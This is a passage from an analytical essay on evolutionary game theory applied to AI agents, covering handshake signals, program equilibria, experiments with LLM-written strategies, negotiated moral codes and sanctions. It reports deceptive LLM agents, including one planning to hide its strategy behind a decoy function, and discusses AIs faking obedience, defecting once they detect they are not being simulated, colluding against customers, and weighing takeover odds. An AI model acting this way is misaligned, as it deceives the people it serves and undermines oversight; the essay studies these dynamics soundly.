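A signal also fails if enough mimics already use it. If mimics make up a share a of the population, handshakers earn 1 + 2m − a, so they earn less than ordinary defectors whenever mimics outnumber them by more than two to one. Heller and Mohlin note that later economists found a related problem in Robson's argument. If the residents already use every available message, the mutants have none left to recognise each other by. In some games, residents can also protect themselves by harming anyone who sends an unfamiliar message, but this doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defectors already treat everyone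 as badly as the game allows.

### How much has to be visible

Robson's mutants recognise each other perfectly. In 2007, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out what selection favours when agents always, sometimes or never observe each other's preferences. In their model, any preference may arise and agents meet at random.

If agents always observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both agents used it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is mutual cooperation. Mutants that treat each other better can invade any less efficient population, essentially through the secret handshake. If agents never observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in points, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For outcomes without random choice, the first result still holds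 when agents almost always observe preferences, and the second when they almost never do. However, an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when agents never observe preferences can become unstable if there is even the slightest chance that they do.

The handshake shows why. Suppose each agent independently has a chance p of recognising its partner's type. Handshakers that defect unless they recognise their own kind earn 1 against defectors and an average of 1 + 3p − p² among themselves. The second payoff is higher for every p above zero, so handshakers can invade a population of defectors even if they recognise each other only one time in ten. But at that rate they average only 1.29 each once they have taken over, because they usually fail to recognise each other and defect.

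A more trusting rule is to cooperate with everyone except recognised outsiders. If all agents follow it, each earns 3. A lone defector earns 5 if unrecognised and 1 if recognised. If the agents recognise it with probability p, it averages 5 − 4p, so they keep it out when p is at least 1/2. Mistaking their own kind for outsiders matters less. If they do so one time in ten, they need to recognise about 53 per cent of defectors instead of 50. Such rules depend on the partner's type, unlike the principles in Avataneo and colleagues' model, which fail in this game when recognition is one-sided.

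### Mimicry and the cost of deception

All these models fix the chance of recognition in advance. Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that mimics could therefore undermine the results, and he and Robson developed the objection in a 2011 survey. People may reveal their feelings through tightened lips or a flash of the eyes, but selection also shapes these signals and how closely they match the feelings. If signalling trustworthiness gives agents an advantage, selection will favour agents that signal it without being trustworthy. Robson and Samuelson concluded that a complete theory must let preferences, signals and reactions to signals evolve together.

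Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each agent has a preference and a level of sophistication, and agents with higher levels lose more points for having them. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If it fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences.

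Mutual cooperation can be stable if and only if the gain from deviating is no greater than the effective cost of deception. The gain from deviating is T − R, the extra payoff an agent gets by defecting instead of cooperating when everyone else cooperates, which is 2 points here. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving an agent of the lowest level.

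Suppose there is only one higher level, which costs an agent 0.5 points per round and lets it deceive its partner 20 per cent of the time. The effective cost is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A deceiver among cooperators earns 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.9, less than the 3 that the others earn, so deceivers disappear. If the deception instead works 40 per cent of the time, the effective cost falls to 1.25, and deceivers earn 3.3 and spread.

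Raising the payoffs has the same effect as lowering the cost of deception. If every payoff in the example rose by half while the cost of deception stayed the same, the gain from deviating would rise from 2 to 3, exceeding the effective cost of 2.5. A population of honest agents may therefore be stable when handling small purchases but not large contracts.

Heller and Mohlin prove that only efficient outcomes can be stable in games without ties between payoffs, so when deception becomes too easy for cooperation to be stable, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state at all. They also prove that when everyone cooperates in a stable population, every agent has the lowest level of sophistication, because an unneeded skill lowers an agent's payoff. Such a population would have no agents already skilled at detecting lies if a new model suddenly made deception easy.

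The model makes deceivers very powerful, which makes the survival of cooperation more impressive. But it also assumes that equally sophisticated agents read each other perfectly, and Heller and Mohlin stress that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Two copies of the same AI model might still hide their instructions from each other. The result also establishes only neutral stability.

### Programs that read each other's code

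An agent's code is harder to fake than a facial expression, because the code can directly determine what the agent does. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

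The simplest example in the Prisoner's Dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 1. The game is played only once, and neither player needs to trust the other.

Tennenholtz proved that programs able to read each other's code can support any combination of average payoffs that independent choices could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. One player could always cooperate and average 1.2 points, while the other cooperates only 40 per cent of the time and averages 4.2. Neither gains by changing its program, because the other would respond by defecting, so readable code can make a bad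 agreement as stable as a good one.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls equilibria based on exact comparison extremely fragile. Two CliqueBots that differ only slightly, perhaps by one renamed variable, defect against each other. If a developer makes a harmless change to 400 of a thousand CliqueBots, the old version earns 2.2 points on average and the new one 1.8, although both are willing to cooperate. The population's average falls from 3 to 2.04.

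One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. This doesn't depend on exact wording, but proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible. Another alternative is to simulate the partner's program. Two programs that simply simulate each other would never finish, since each simulation would start another. In 2019, Oesterheld devised a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its partner and cooperates if the simulated partner does. With ε = 0.1, two such programs go through nine nested simulations on average before one cooperates immediately, which makes each program above it in the chain cooperate too.

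The chain works like a repeated game in which each simulation is a round and each program copies the previous move. Oesterheld's program corresponds to Tit for Tat, with 1 − ε as the chance of another round. Since Tit for Tat requires that chance to be at least 2/3, ε can be at most 1/3. Agents that meet only once can therefore get the benefits of a long relationship by simulating repeated interaction.

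With three players, each simulation may start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary earlier rounds there were. Each program runs all the others for those rounds and responds to the whole history. Every layer of simulation has fewer rounds left, so the process ends. The researchers prove that such programs can reach any combination of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. The programs need to store and reuse simulation results, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite.

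Without shared random numbers, agents that simulate each other can sustain fewer agreements. In one example, three pirates can split 30 pieces of gold equally, but each can try to run off with more. A pirate whose program defects at random three-quarters of the time can expect more than 10 pieces, however the others' programs respond. Its random number stays the same throughout their simulations, so they see it defect either every time or not at all. When they do see it defect, they can't coordinate their response.

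### Why a program equilibrium may not last

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by unilaterally switching programs, but some switches may leave payoffs unchanged. Cooper and colleagues point out that if one program in an equilibrium of their programs always takes the same action, replacing it with any other program that takes that action leaves everyone's payoffs unchanged. They count this as an advantage because harmless rewrites no longer destroy cooperation. In an evolving population, the equal payoffs also allow other programs to enter by drift.

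If every agent uses Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.1, unconditional cooperators can drift in as they do among Tit for Tat agents at w = 0.9. Defectors can again invade once the unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent of the population. Here the unconditional cooperators may have an advantage from the start, because they don't have to run simulations.

When agents can read each other's code, a new kind of mutant can recognise unconditional cooperators and defect only against them. Unlike the careful mutant among the Tit for Tat agents, it doesn't have to risk a defection to find out who would retaliate. If reading code doesn't lower its payoff, it therefore gains as soon as there is a single unconditional cooperator. It still cooperates with the residents, and it protects the population much as Pavlov does, by removing the cooperators that defectors could exploit.

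CliqueBot, by contrast, is an ESS. Any mutant has different code, so it earns at most 1 against the residents, while they earn 3 against each other. The exact comparison that makes CliqueBots defect against harmless rewrites also stops other programs from drifting in. The invasion barrier against unconditional defectors is as high as it can be. Against a rewritten CliqueBot it is 50 per cent, so a developer can replace the old version by updating more than half of the population at once. A developer has to choose between exact comparison, which preserves the wording of a code, and simulation, which lets it change as long as the behaviour stays the same for now.

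### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs in this research by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 existing ones for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best of the twelve models, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' class names and comments removed, and 84 per cent with nearly all names replaced by meaningless strings.

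This accuracy looks sufficient for the trusting rule, which requires recognising only half of the defectors. But a program that starts to defect in round 11, or that defects only against partners that make a mistake, would count as cooperative in this test, and a deceptive designer would choose such a program.

In the main experiment, copies of the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote programs under one of three instructions. "Payoff maximisers" were told to score as many points as possible. "Cooperative" agents had the same aim but were also told to cooperate where possible, not deceive or harm their partners, and defend themselves if necessary. "Deceptive" agents were told that they could mislead their opponents whenever it was to their advantage. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words and turned it into code.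 The program could also read the opponent's current code while playing.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. The players' combined score is highest if each takes only its own colour.

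Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner entered the average payoffs between the three types into the replicator equation, starting from equal shares. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced all the cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and which one prevails depends on the initial shares, as with protocols A and B. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like Tit for Tat are easy to write there, while the Coin Game requires harder reasoning about space and time.

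The deceptive agents were not especially good at deceiving. They attempted more exploitation than the others and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types generally did best with a cooperative partner. The deceptive agents' instruction allowed deception only where it was advantageous, so the stable "deceptive" population could include agents that wrote honest, reciprocal programs.

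One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in the Coin Game and hide this from anyone reading its code. It intended to use a decoy function with a harmless name and a comment describing the method as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program contained neither, and the prediction was visible in the code. The coding instructions had forbidden comments, which may partly explain this.

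The experiment is weak evidence about what visible values do under selection. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In later rounds, agents mostly adjusted their programs in response to what they had seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they replaced code-reading with rules based on past moves, so cooperation may have survived through ordinary reciprocity. The replicator equation also treats the measured averages as exact and includes only these three types, all based on one model.

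Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested a less brittle version of CliqueBot, meant to cooperate with similar code rather than identical code. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write pairs of these programs without letting the two writers coordinate. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating initially and using Tit for Tat if the comparison was inconclusive, so similarity may not explain the result. The experiment also did not include a mimic, which could copy most of a partner's code and change only the line that returns the final move.

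### What an AI agent can show

A real agent can show its partner much less than its complete source code. Developers publish rules for their models, but these usually leave some behaviour open. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* compares several of these sets of rules. OpenAI's Model Spec has rules that developers and users cannot override, but it also lets them customise some behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly combines hard constraints with adjustable behaviour. Google lets developers vary the filters for several kinds of harmful content but always blocks certain core harms. A partner that knows which model it is dealing with therefore knows at most the fixed part of its rules. The user's instructions, which the partner never sees, may affect whether the agent keeps its word in a negotiation.

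An agent's identity is becoming easier to disclose. The Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard for communication between agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing details such as its provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card does not certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. Partners can sometimes also guess the model from its writing style, but they can infer little about its instructions that way.

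A reliable identity can still help, because it lets partners pool their experience of an agent. Suppose one version of an agent cheats in 1 per cent of its deals. A partner that makes ten deals with it has about a 90 per cent chance of never being cheated, in which case it won't discover the problem. If a hundred partners with ten deals each share their records, they are almost certain to find at least one case of cheating. This works only if the card identifies everything that affects the agent's conduct. If an operator can change the agent's instructions without changing the version on the card, a cheating copy can use the good record of honest copies.

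Code can reveal more, since others can inspect it, test it and sometimes prove that it has certain properties. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give this as a reason for using programs, but they did not try formal proofs, and they leave open whether code written by language models could be formally verified. A proof is also of limited use if the code passes each decision to a neural network. It might show that an agent can never spend more than a fixed amount, because ordinary software can enforce that limit, but it could hardly show that the agent will negotiate honestly.

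Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could also describe language models whose "programs" are prompts written by people. A constitution would then be code that other agents could read. But the model has to interpret it, and different models can behave differently when given the same text. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when instructed to be selfish, so a partner that read and believed those instructions would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

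Running the agent avoids the problem of interpretation, since the partner sees what the model does with its instructions. This requires access to the model and to instructions that a firm may want to keep secret. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real interaction. Cooper and colleagues' programs meet this condition by design, because a simulated program receives the same kind of input as one playing for points. An agent that could recognise a simulation would cooperate in it and defect afterwards, so its partner would have spent resources on a simulation that misled it.

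## A moral code that agents negotiate and choose

Agents that can read each other's rules can also bargain over them. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024) proposes that AI agents arrive at a moral code by negotiating until they agree on rules that let them cooperate. The agents may be selfish and want entirely different things. But most goals are easier to reach with money, computing power and protection from harm, so nearly every agent can gain from cooperation.

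A moral code in Hutchins's sense only forbids some actions and makes a few others compulsory, such as paying taxes. Within these limits, each agent does whatever serves its goal best, whereas a strategy in game theory tells an agent what to do. In his example, one agent wants to make paperclips, another wants profit and a third wants to preserve biodiversity. At first the paperclip maker accepts no limits, the profit seeker trades only by consent, and the conservationist avoids violence. Under pressure from the others, each adds restrictions until all three share a code. The paperclip maker, for example, may buy its steel instead of seizing it. The shared code should leave every agent as free to pursue its goal as the others' freedom allows.

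To find candidate rules, an agent first notes which actions of others helped or harmed it. It then generalises from these cases, concluding, for example, that killing disrupts trade. Finally, it asks whether agents in general could pursue their goals better or worse if everyone were allowed, or required, to act that way. Hutchins takes this last step from Kant, but he expects agents to disagree about the answers and to settle on a code through bargaining or majority vote.

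Since nobody can see an agent's goals, Hutchins wants codes to consist of simple rules about actions, so that others can check compliance. This works well for a ban on killing but less well for honesty, which he also expects every code to include, because a partner often can't tell a lie from a mistake.

Hutchins would like to show that good codes are stable Nash equilibria and that gradual improvement leads to codes that humans would call good, but he proves neither. A code can be stable only if other agents treat rule-breakers differently, because a code takes options away from an agent. If the agent drops a rule and nobody reacts, it can still do everything it did before and may find something better, so it never does worse. Hendrycks's agent that is told only not to get caught breaking the law is an example. Hutchins accepts that a code without enforcement attracts free riders, agents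 that enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing, so his codes oblige members to detect offenders and shun or punish them. That leaves the problem of what makes members carry out this duty, which comes up again with the economy of agents with written constitutions.

### A simulation with two levels

Hutchins proposes testing moral codes by simulation. He considers the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma too simple, because agents meet only in pairs, can't talk, and can't join forces against a cheat. The game also makes no distinction between a strategy and a code. His simulated world would have trade, combat, specialised work and competing groups.

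All members of a group would have the same code, written in a formal language that lets a program detect violations. Each agent would learn by trial and error what best served its own goal under that code. The codes would evolve more slowly, as successful groups passed on slightly changed versions of theirs. The two processes would conflict, because agents would look for loopholes while selection among groups would favour codes without harmful ones. Hutchins considers this conflict the main thing to study.

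The essay reports no results from such a simulation. The design also leaves out negotiation, which Hutchins thought was probably beyond the language models of 2024. Agents would be born into a group and could not choose another code. The simulation could therefore show which codes help groups and how agents exploit them, but not whether agents would adopt a code or keep it. Language models now revise written rules, as on Chassang's farms, so a new version of the design could let agents choose their code.

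### Keeping an agreement

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that keeping agreements can be rational even for agents that care only about their own goals. He compared a straightforward maximiser, which breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits it, with a constrained maximiser, which keeps its agreements with partners it expects to do the same and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people can recognise each other's dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing.

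Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q. If a share r of the population is constrained, then with the usual payoffs constrained maximisers earn 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q on average and straightforward ones earn 1 + 4rq. The constrained maximisers do better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

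p must be more than twice q when nearly everyone is constrained, and more than 6.5 times q when only a tenth of the population is. Agents that are willing to make agreements therefore still need to recognise each other's values.

Peter Danielson, also a philosopher, turned such agents into computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His programs could examine each other's principles before acting. One program, the "reciprocal cooperator", cooperates only if its partner would otherwise defect, so it exploits unconditional cooperators, as the code-reading mutant does. It earns as much as a constrained maximiser from partners that insist on cooperation, but it earns 5 rather than 3 from unconditional cooperators. Self-interested agents would therefore choose this harsher principle over constrained maximisation wherever unconditional cooperators exist.

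Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), cite Gauthier and outline a system in which software agents bargain while playing a series of different games. An agent can propose a rule for a certain situation, others can accept or reject it, and rules that last through repeated games join a shared code of conduct. But Nallur and Collier assume that agents always comply with a code they have agreed to, while Gauthier tried to justify that compliance. They describe the system as work in progress and report no results.

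### A contract between humans and AIs

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes including humans in the agreement. She argues that AI systems have reason to fake obedience as long as humans threaten them with deletion or retraining. Her "Synthetic Social Contract" would make deletion a crime and give AIs ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need. In return, AIs would pay taxes and be legally responsible for their actions.

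Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligent AI would remain loyal once it had these rights. It might have made moral values part of its identity. It would still depend on humans for power and supplies, and a war would put its survival at risk. Other AIs would also help suppress a rebel, because the contract protects them from each other as well as from humans. She doesn't model any of this formally, and she says no arrangement can guarantee peace.

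Such rights could change an AI's incentives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values peace at 1, a successful takeover at 1.5 and a failed one at 0. It prefers peace as long as a takeover has less than a two-thirds chance of success. If legal rights raise the value of peace to 1.2, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. But the chance of success rises as AIs become more capable, and Sekatskaya allows that they might eventually automate all physical work and no longer need humans.

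She compares an AI that could delete its own moral sense to a person offered a "Psychopathy Pill", which would stop them caring about babies. Someone who cares about babies refuses the pill, even for a reward. This is a good reason to expect an agent to protect a value it really holds, but the value can still be lost from a population. If one agent in a thousand takes the pill and is then copied 10 per cent faster than the rest, its descendants make up half the population in a little over 70 rounds.

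A ban on deletion would also weaken breeders' defence of a designed value, because monitors can keep the value stable by discarding enough deviants in each round. If monitors may not discard any, every deviant with a copying advantage spreads unless the contract limits copying. Sekatskaya leaves open how the law should count agents that can copy themselves.

### Choosing by imitation

In all these proposals, agents adopt values by choice. Whether the ESS tests still apply depends on how they choose. Suppose each agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent's payoff is higher, the first agent adopts its code with a probability proportional to the difference. The shares of the codes then follow the replicator equation, even though no agent dies or gets copied.

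For example, suppose 60 per cent of agents follow code A and earn 3, while 40 per cent follow code B and earn 2. When one agent looks at another, the chance that a B agent looks at an A agent is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The difference in earnings is 1 and no A agent switches to B, so A's share grows at a rate of 0.24 × 1 = 0.24. The replicator equation gives the same rate, 0.6 × (3 − 2.6) = 0.24, where 2.6 is the average earnings.

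With more than two codes, the net flow from code j to code i is xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ), where x is a code's share and f is its earnings. Summing these flows over all j gives the replicator equation, xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ is the population's average earnings. In *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, Sandholm (2010) uses such a derivation to show that economists can read an equation devised for natural selection in animals as a model of imitation. His later handbook chapter, *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics*, shows that the same equation results if agents don't compare earnings but copy others more readily either when their own earnings are low or when the others' earnings are high.

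If agents or their users copy whatever earns more, a developer can still use the whole ESS analysis. It may not apply to other forms of copying. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that a strategy that always earns less than another can survive if agents tend to favour either common or rare strategies. A moral rule that lowers agents' earnings might therefore last because agents adopt it partly for its popularity.

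Whom agents copy also matters. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) examines a "best-shot" game, in which one contributor is enough to benefit all its neighbours. Suppose one agent checks the software it shares with its neighbours for security flaws. Checking takes effort, so neighbours that don't check are better off than the agent that does. If agents copy neighbours that are better off, they stop checking one after another until nobody does, unless everyone was checking at the start. Each agent would then gain by checking, but none starts because it has no checking neighbour to copy.

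### Choosing the best reply

An agent can also work out which code would earn it the most given what the others are doing now, which game theorists call its best reply. Unlike an agent that copies others, it can choose a code that nobody uses, so in the best-shot game it would start checking again.

The same ability can prevent cooperation from starting. In a population of 990 defectors and ten "secret handshake" agents, which cooperate only with those that give their signal, defectors earn 1 and handshakers earn 1.02. Under imitation, the handshakers spread until mutation produces a mimic, which gives the signal and then defects. Agents that look for their best reply can see that mimicking would earn 1.04, so they start doing it immediately, and the handshakers never become common.

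Whether a population settles can also depend on the rule by which agents change strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three moves cycle forever under the replicator equation, but they approach one third each if agents choose best replies.

Sandholm's main theorem shows that one kind of stability survives these differences. It concerns a regular ESS, which means that every strategy not in use earns strictly less than those in use. (A further condition matters only when payoffs don't come from simple pairwise games.) A population near a regular ESS returns to it under each of the following rules:

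- Agents switch to their best reply.
- Agents consider one alternative at a time and switch if it earns more than their current strategy.
- Agents consider one alternative at a time and switch if it earns more than the population's average.

The mathematician Ross Cressman showed in 1997 that a regular ESS is also stable under imitation, except in some degenerate cases. Sandholm left open whether the theorem holds for every ESS.

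Some of the earlier conclusions therefore don't depend on how agents choose. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is stable under all these rules. Unfortunately, so is universal defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem doesn't cover Tit for Tat, because unconditional cooperators earn as much among Tit for Tat agents as those agents do. Nor does it cover any other code with a punishment that nobody currently needs to use. It applies only to small disturbances and doesn't give the size of the invasion barrier. When there are two codes, the barrier is the same under all these rules, because agents always move towards the code that earns more.

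### Switching together

An agent that chooses a best reply in this sense is short-sighted, because it takes everyone else's present behaviour as given. Agents that can negotiate may also agree on a change that benefits them only if many of them make it.

In the earlier coordination game, a thousand agents stuck on protocol B would all earn more on protocol A, but only once more than 400 have switched. The agents could sign an agreement that takes effect when 450 have signed. Signers risk nothing before then, and once the 450 switch, they earn more than the others, who then have a reason to follow.

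In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement like this isn't enough. A thousand defectors would all gain by switching to cooperation together, but each would then gain even more by breaking the agreement. So neither cooperation nor defection is stable under a test such as Newton's, which lets both single agents and whole groups change strategy. The agents need something that makes the agreement binding, such as sanctions or programs that others can read.

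Agents can also abandon a good code together. Suppose two agents that deal honestly with customers earn 3 each when they work together, while two that collude against customers earn 4 each. An honest agent refuses to work with a colluder, so both earn 0. A lone colluder therefore earns nothing, and honesty is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Yet all the agents would earn more if they switched to collusion together. If partners are random, collusion starts to spread once 429 agents out of 1,000 collude, because colluders then earn more on average than honest agents. Two colluders are enough if they can arrange to deal only with each other.

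The customers lose, but they have no vote because they aren't part of the agents' game. This is a serious gap in the proposal that agents should negotiate their own morality. Hutchins tests a rule by whether it helps or hinders the other agents in the group, so the test protects humans only if they count as members. Even then, members with little to offer or withhold may get little from the bargaining.

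### Free riders inside a successful group

Hutchins expects groups with better codes to displace other groups or have their codes copied. This may not happen even when a better code makes a group far more successful, because free riders inside the group do better than the members who follow the code.

Suppose two groups have 100 agents each. One starts with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. Agents play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma within their own group, and each leaves one copy for every point it earns. After one round, the first group has grown to 289 agents and the second to 129. The share of cooperators has fallen in both groups, but it has risen from 50 to 59 per cent overall because the first group grew much faster. After two rounds, it is 64 per cent. But defectors keep gaining share within the first group, and after four rounds the overall share of cooperators is 47 per cent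 and falling.

Competition between groups can offset this only if it works fast enough. *The Evolution of Moral Codes of Behavior* (Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert, 2006) cites earlier work in which group competition had to be at least an order of magnitude faster than selection among individuals to sustain cooperation in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma. In Hutchins's simulation, the group codes would change slowly while individual agents learned quickly. His design would therefore favour free riders if the codes only recommended cooperation, so its success depends on the enforcement the codes contain.

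### Sanctions and rival societies

Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert add sanctions to the competition between groups. In their model, a strategy consists of an action and a moral code, which is the set of actions the agent punishes in others. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. In their main example, punishment takes 2 points from the offender and 1 from the punisher.

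If a share s of a cooperating society punishes defectors, a lone defector earns 4 − 2s, which is less than the cooperators' 3 when more than half of the members punish. But punishment goes unused while everyone cooperates, so members can lose it by drift, as with Tit for Tat's retaliation, until only half of them still punish. After that, a single mistake can start a collapse into defection. To return to cooperation, half of the society would have to become punishing cooperators by mistake at the same time. With only one society, universal defection is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning that if mistakes are very rare, the society spends almost all of its time there in the long run.

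Competition among several societies that occasionally fight wars in pairs can reverse this result. Only the society with the higher average payoff can win a war, and if it does, a member-for-member copy of it replaces the loser. Once one society cooperates, its victories spread cooperation to all the others. If cooperation later collapses in one society, a copy of a cooperative neighbour soon replaces that society. Cooperation disappears only if it collapses in all the societies at about the same time.

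With n societies of m members each, establishing cooperation takes about m/2 simultaneous mistakes, and destroying it takes at least n. Cooperation is therefore the long-run outcome if n is greater than m/2. A thousand agents meet this condition in 25 groups of 40 but not in 20 groups of 50. For other games, Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert prove that having more societies than members per society is enough, provided the punishment outweighs the gain from breaking the rule.

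A stronger sanction also needs fewer agents to impose it. With the usual temptation payoff of 5, a penalty of 4 works if half of the members impose it, while a penalty of 2.5 requires 80 per cent of them. A penalty below 2 can't sustain cooperation. In games with more than two actions, a society whose sanctions are too weak for the best outcome may still settle on a better outcome than it would reach without a code.

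Rewards for good conduct don't last in this model. When everyone follows a rule, being willing to punish offenders doesn't lower an agent's payoff, because there are none to punish, but rewarding good conduct lowers it every time. Selection therefore removes the rewards. They can still help a society become cooperative. Among defectors, a promise to reward cooperators doesn't lower an agent's payoff, so it can spread by drift. Once more than half of the members make that promise, cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting, and members begin to cooperate. They then stop giving rewards, and punishment may take their place. When both rewards and punishment are available, two societies can be enough to sustain a code in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

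These results describe the very long run. With 25 societies of 40 members, each making a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the expected wait before 20 members of any one society make a mistake in the same round is more than 10²⁷ rounds. Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert consider a shortcut in which a "prophet" occasionally announces a code and each member of the society adopts it with some fixed probability. Such an announcement can replace many separate mistakes, as can a successful negotiation or a developer who installs a code in a whole group at once.

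The most questionable assumption is that the weaker society never wins a war. Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert say that if it had any chance of winning, no code based on punishment alone would evolve. They suspect that a code could still emerge if rewards were also available and there were many societies, but they don't prove it. A famine that eliminates weaker societies would have the same effect as war. For AI agents, the counterpart might be a market in which failing firms adopt the agents of successful ones. But markets don't always favour the firm whose agents cooperate best, because a firm may succeed through lower prices or better advertising.

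For having many groups to protect cooperation, the groups must also fail independently. If all 25 groups use agents from the same supplier, one faulty update can remove the punishers from every group at once, leaving no cooperative group to replace the others.

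## An economy of agents with written constitutions

A code that relies on sanctions lasts only if agents keep imposing them. Chassang's farm economy is a harder test of this than most models, because the rule its agents enforce benefits humans and slows the agents' own growth. He analyses the economy first with simple mathematical types and then with language models running the farms.

### The farming game

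Half of the farms grow barley and the other half grow hops, and it takes both to make beer. Each round has three stages:

1. Planting: each farm chooses a seed, which determines its yield.
2. Trading: barley farms meet hops farms in random pairs. Both partners read each other's constitution and accept or refuse the trade. If either refuses, neither makes any beer.
3. Expansion: each farm sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest. Some farms then die, and a farm's chance of winning each vacant place is proportional to its investment.

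In the mathematical version, every farm yields 1 unit. A farm that trades and keeps everything invests 1, a farm that trades and sends half to humans invests 0.5, and a farm that doesn't trade invests nothing. Suppose 99 of 100 farms share half and trade with anyone, and one keeps everything. If 40 farms die each round, the selfish type is expected to pass half of the population in the 15th round.

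Sharing farms lose ground to selfish ones, as cooperators do to defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, earning 3 points each rather than 1, whereas a group of sharing farms invests half as much as a group of selfish ones. Chassang contrasts his problem with the one in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), where punishing puts the individual at a disadvantage but can spread between groups, because groups that punish cooperate more and do better.

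Competition between groups would only harm the value designed into the farms. In the wars that Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert describe, the society with the higher average payoff wins, and here that would be the selfish one. This threat doesn't arise in Chassang's model, which has a fixed number of farms and no second economy. But if new land were divided between a sharing economy and a selfish one of equal size in proportion to their investments, the selfish one would get two-thirds of it. Refusing to trade with selfish farms would help the sharing economy only if the selfish one needed its crops.

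### Why enforcement unravels from the top

The obvious defence is for sharing farms to trade only with other farms that share. Chassang calls such farms altruistic enforcers. A lone selfish farm among them finds no trading partner, so it invests nothing and disappears.

Enforcers are vulnerable to undemanding farms, which share but trade with everyone. No farm refuses to trade with them, because they share. When there are no selfish farms, undemanding farms invest as much as enforcers, so they can spread by random drift, like unconditional cooperators among Tit for Tat agents. When some farms are selfish, undemanding farms do better than enforcers. If 2 per cent of farms are selfish, an enforcer goes without a partner 2 per cent of the time and invests 0.49 on average, while an undemanding farm always trades and invests 0.5. Once more than half of the farms trade with everyone, a rare selfish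 farm invests more than 0.5 on average, and selfishness spreads.

This makes refusing trade harder to preserve than Tit for Tat's retaliation. An agent that retaliates limits its own losses to a defector, so a few defectors help keep retaliation common. But a farm that refuses to trade with a selfish partner loses a trade and protects only other farms. A developer who added selfish farms to preserve enforcement would therefore speed up its loss.

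A second rule could be to refuse farms that trade with selfish ones. But a farm can drop this second rule without being refused, and once the rule is gone, nothing protects the first. A third rule to protect the second has the same problem. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable. He takes the highest rule that any farm in the population follows and removes it from one farm's constitution. No other farm checks for that rule, so the changed farm finds at least as many partners as before and invests at least as much. Farms with the changed constitution therefore never decline relative to the unchanged farms, and the population doesn't return to its original state.

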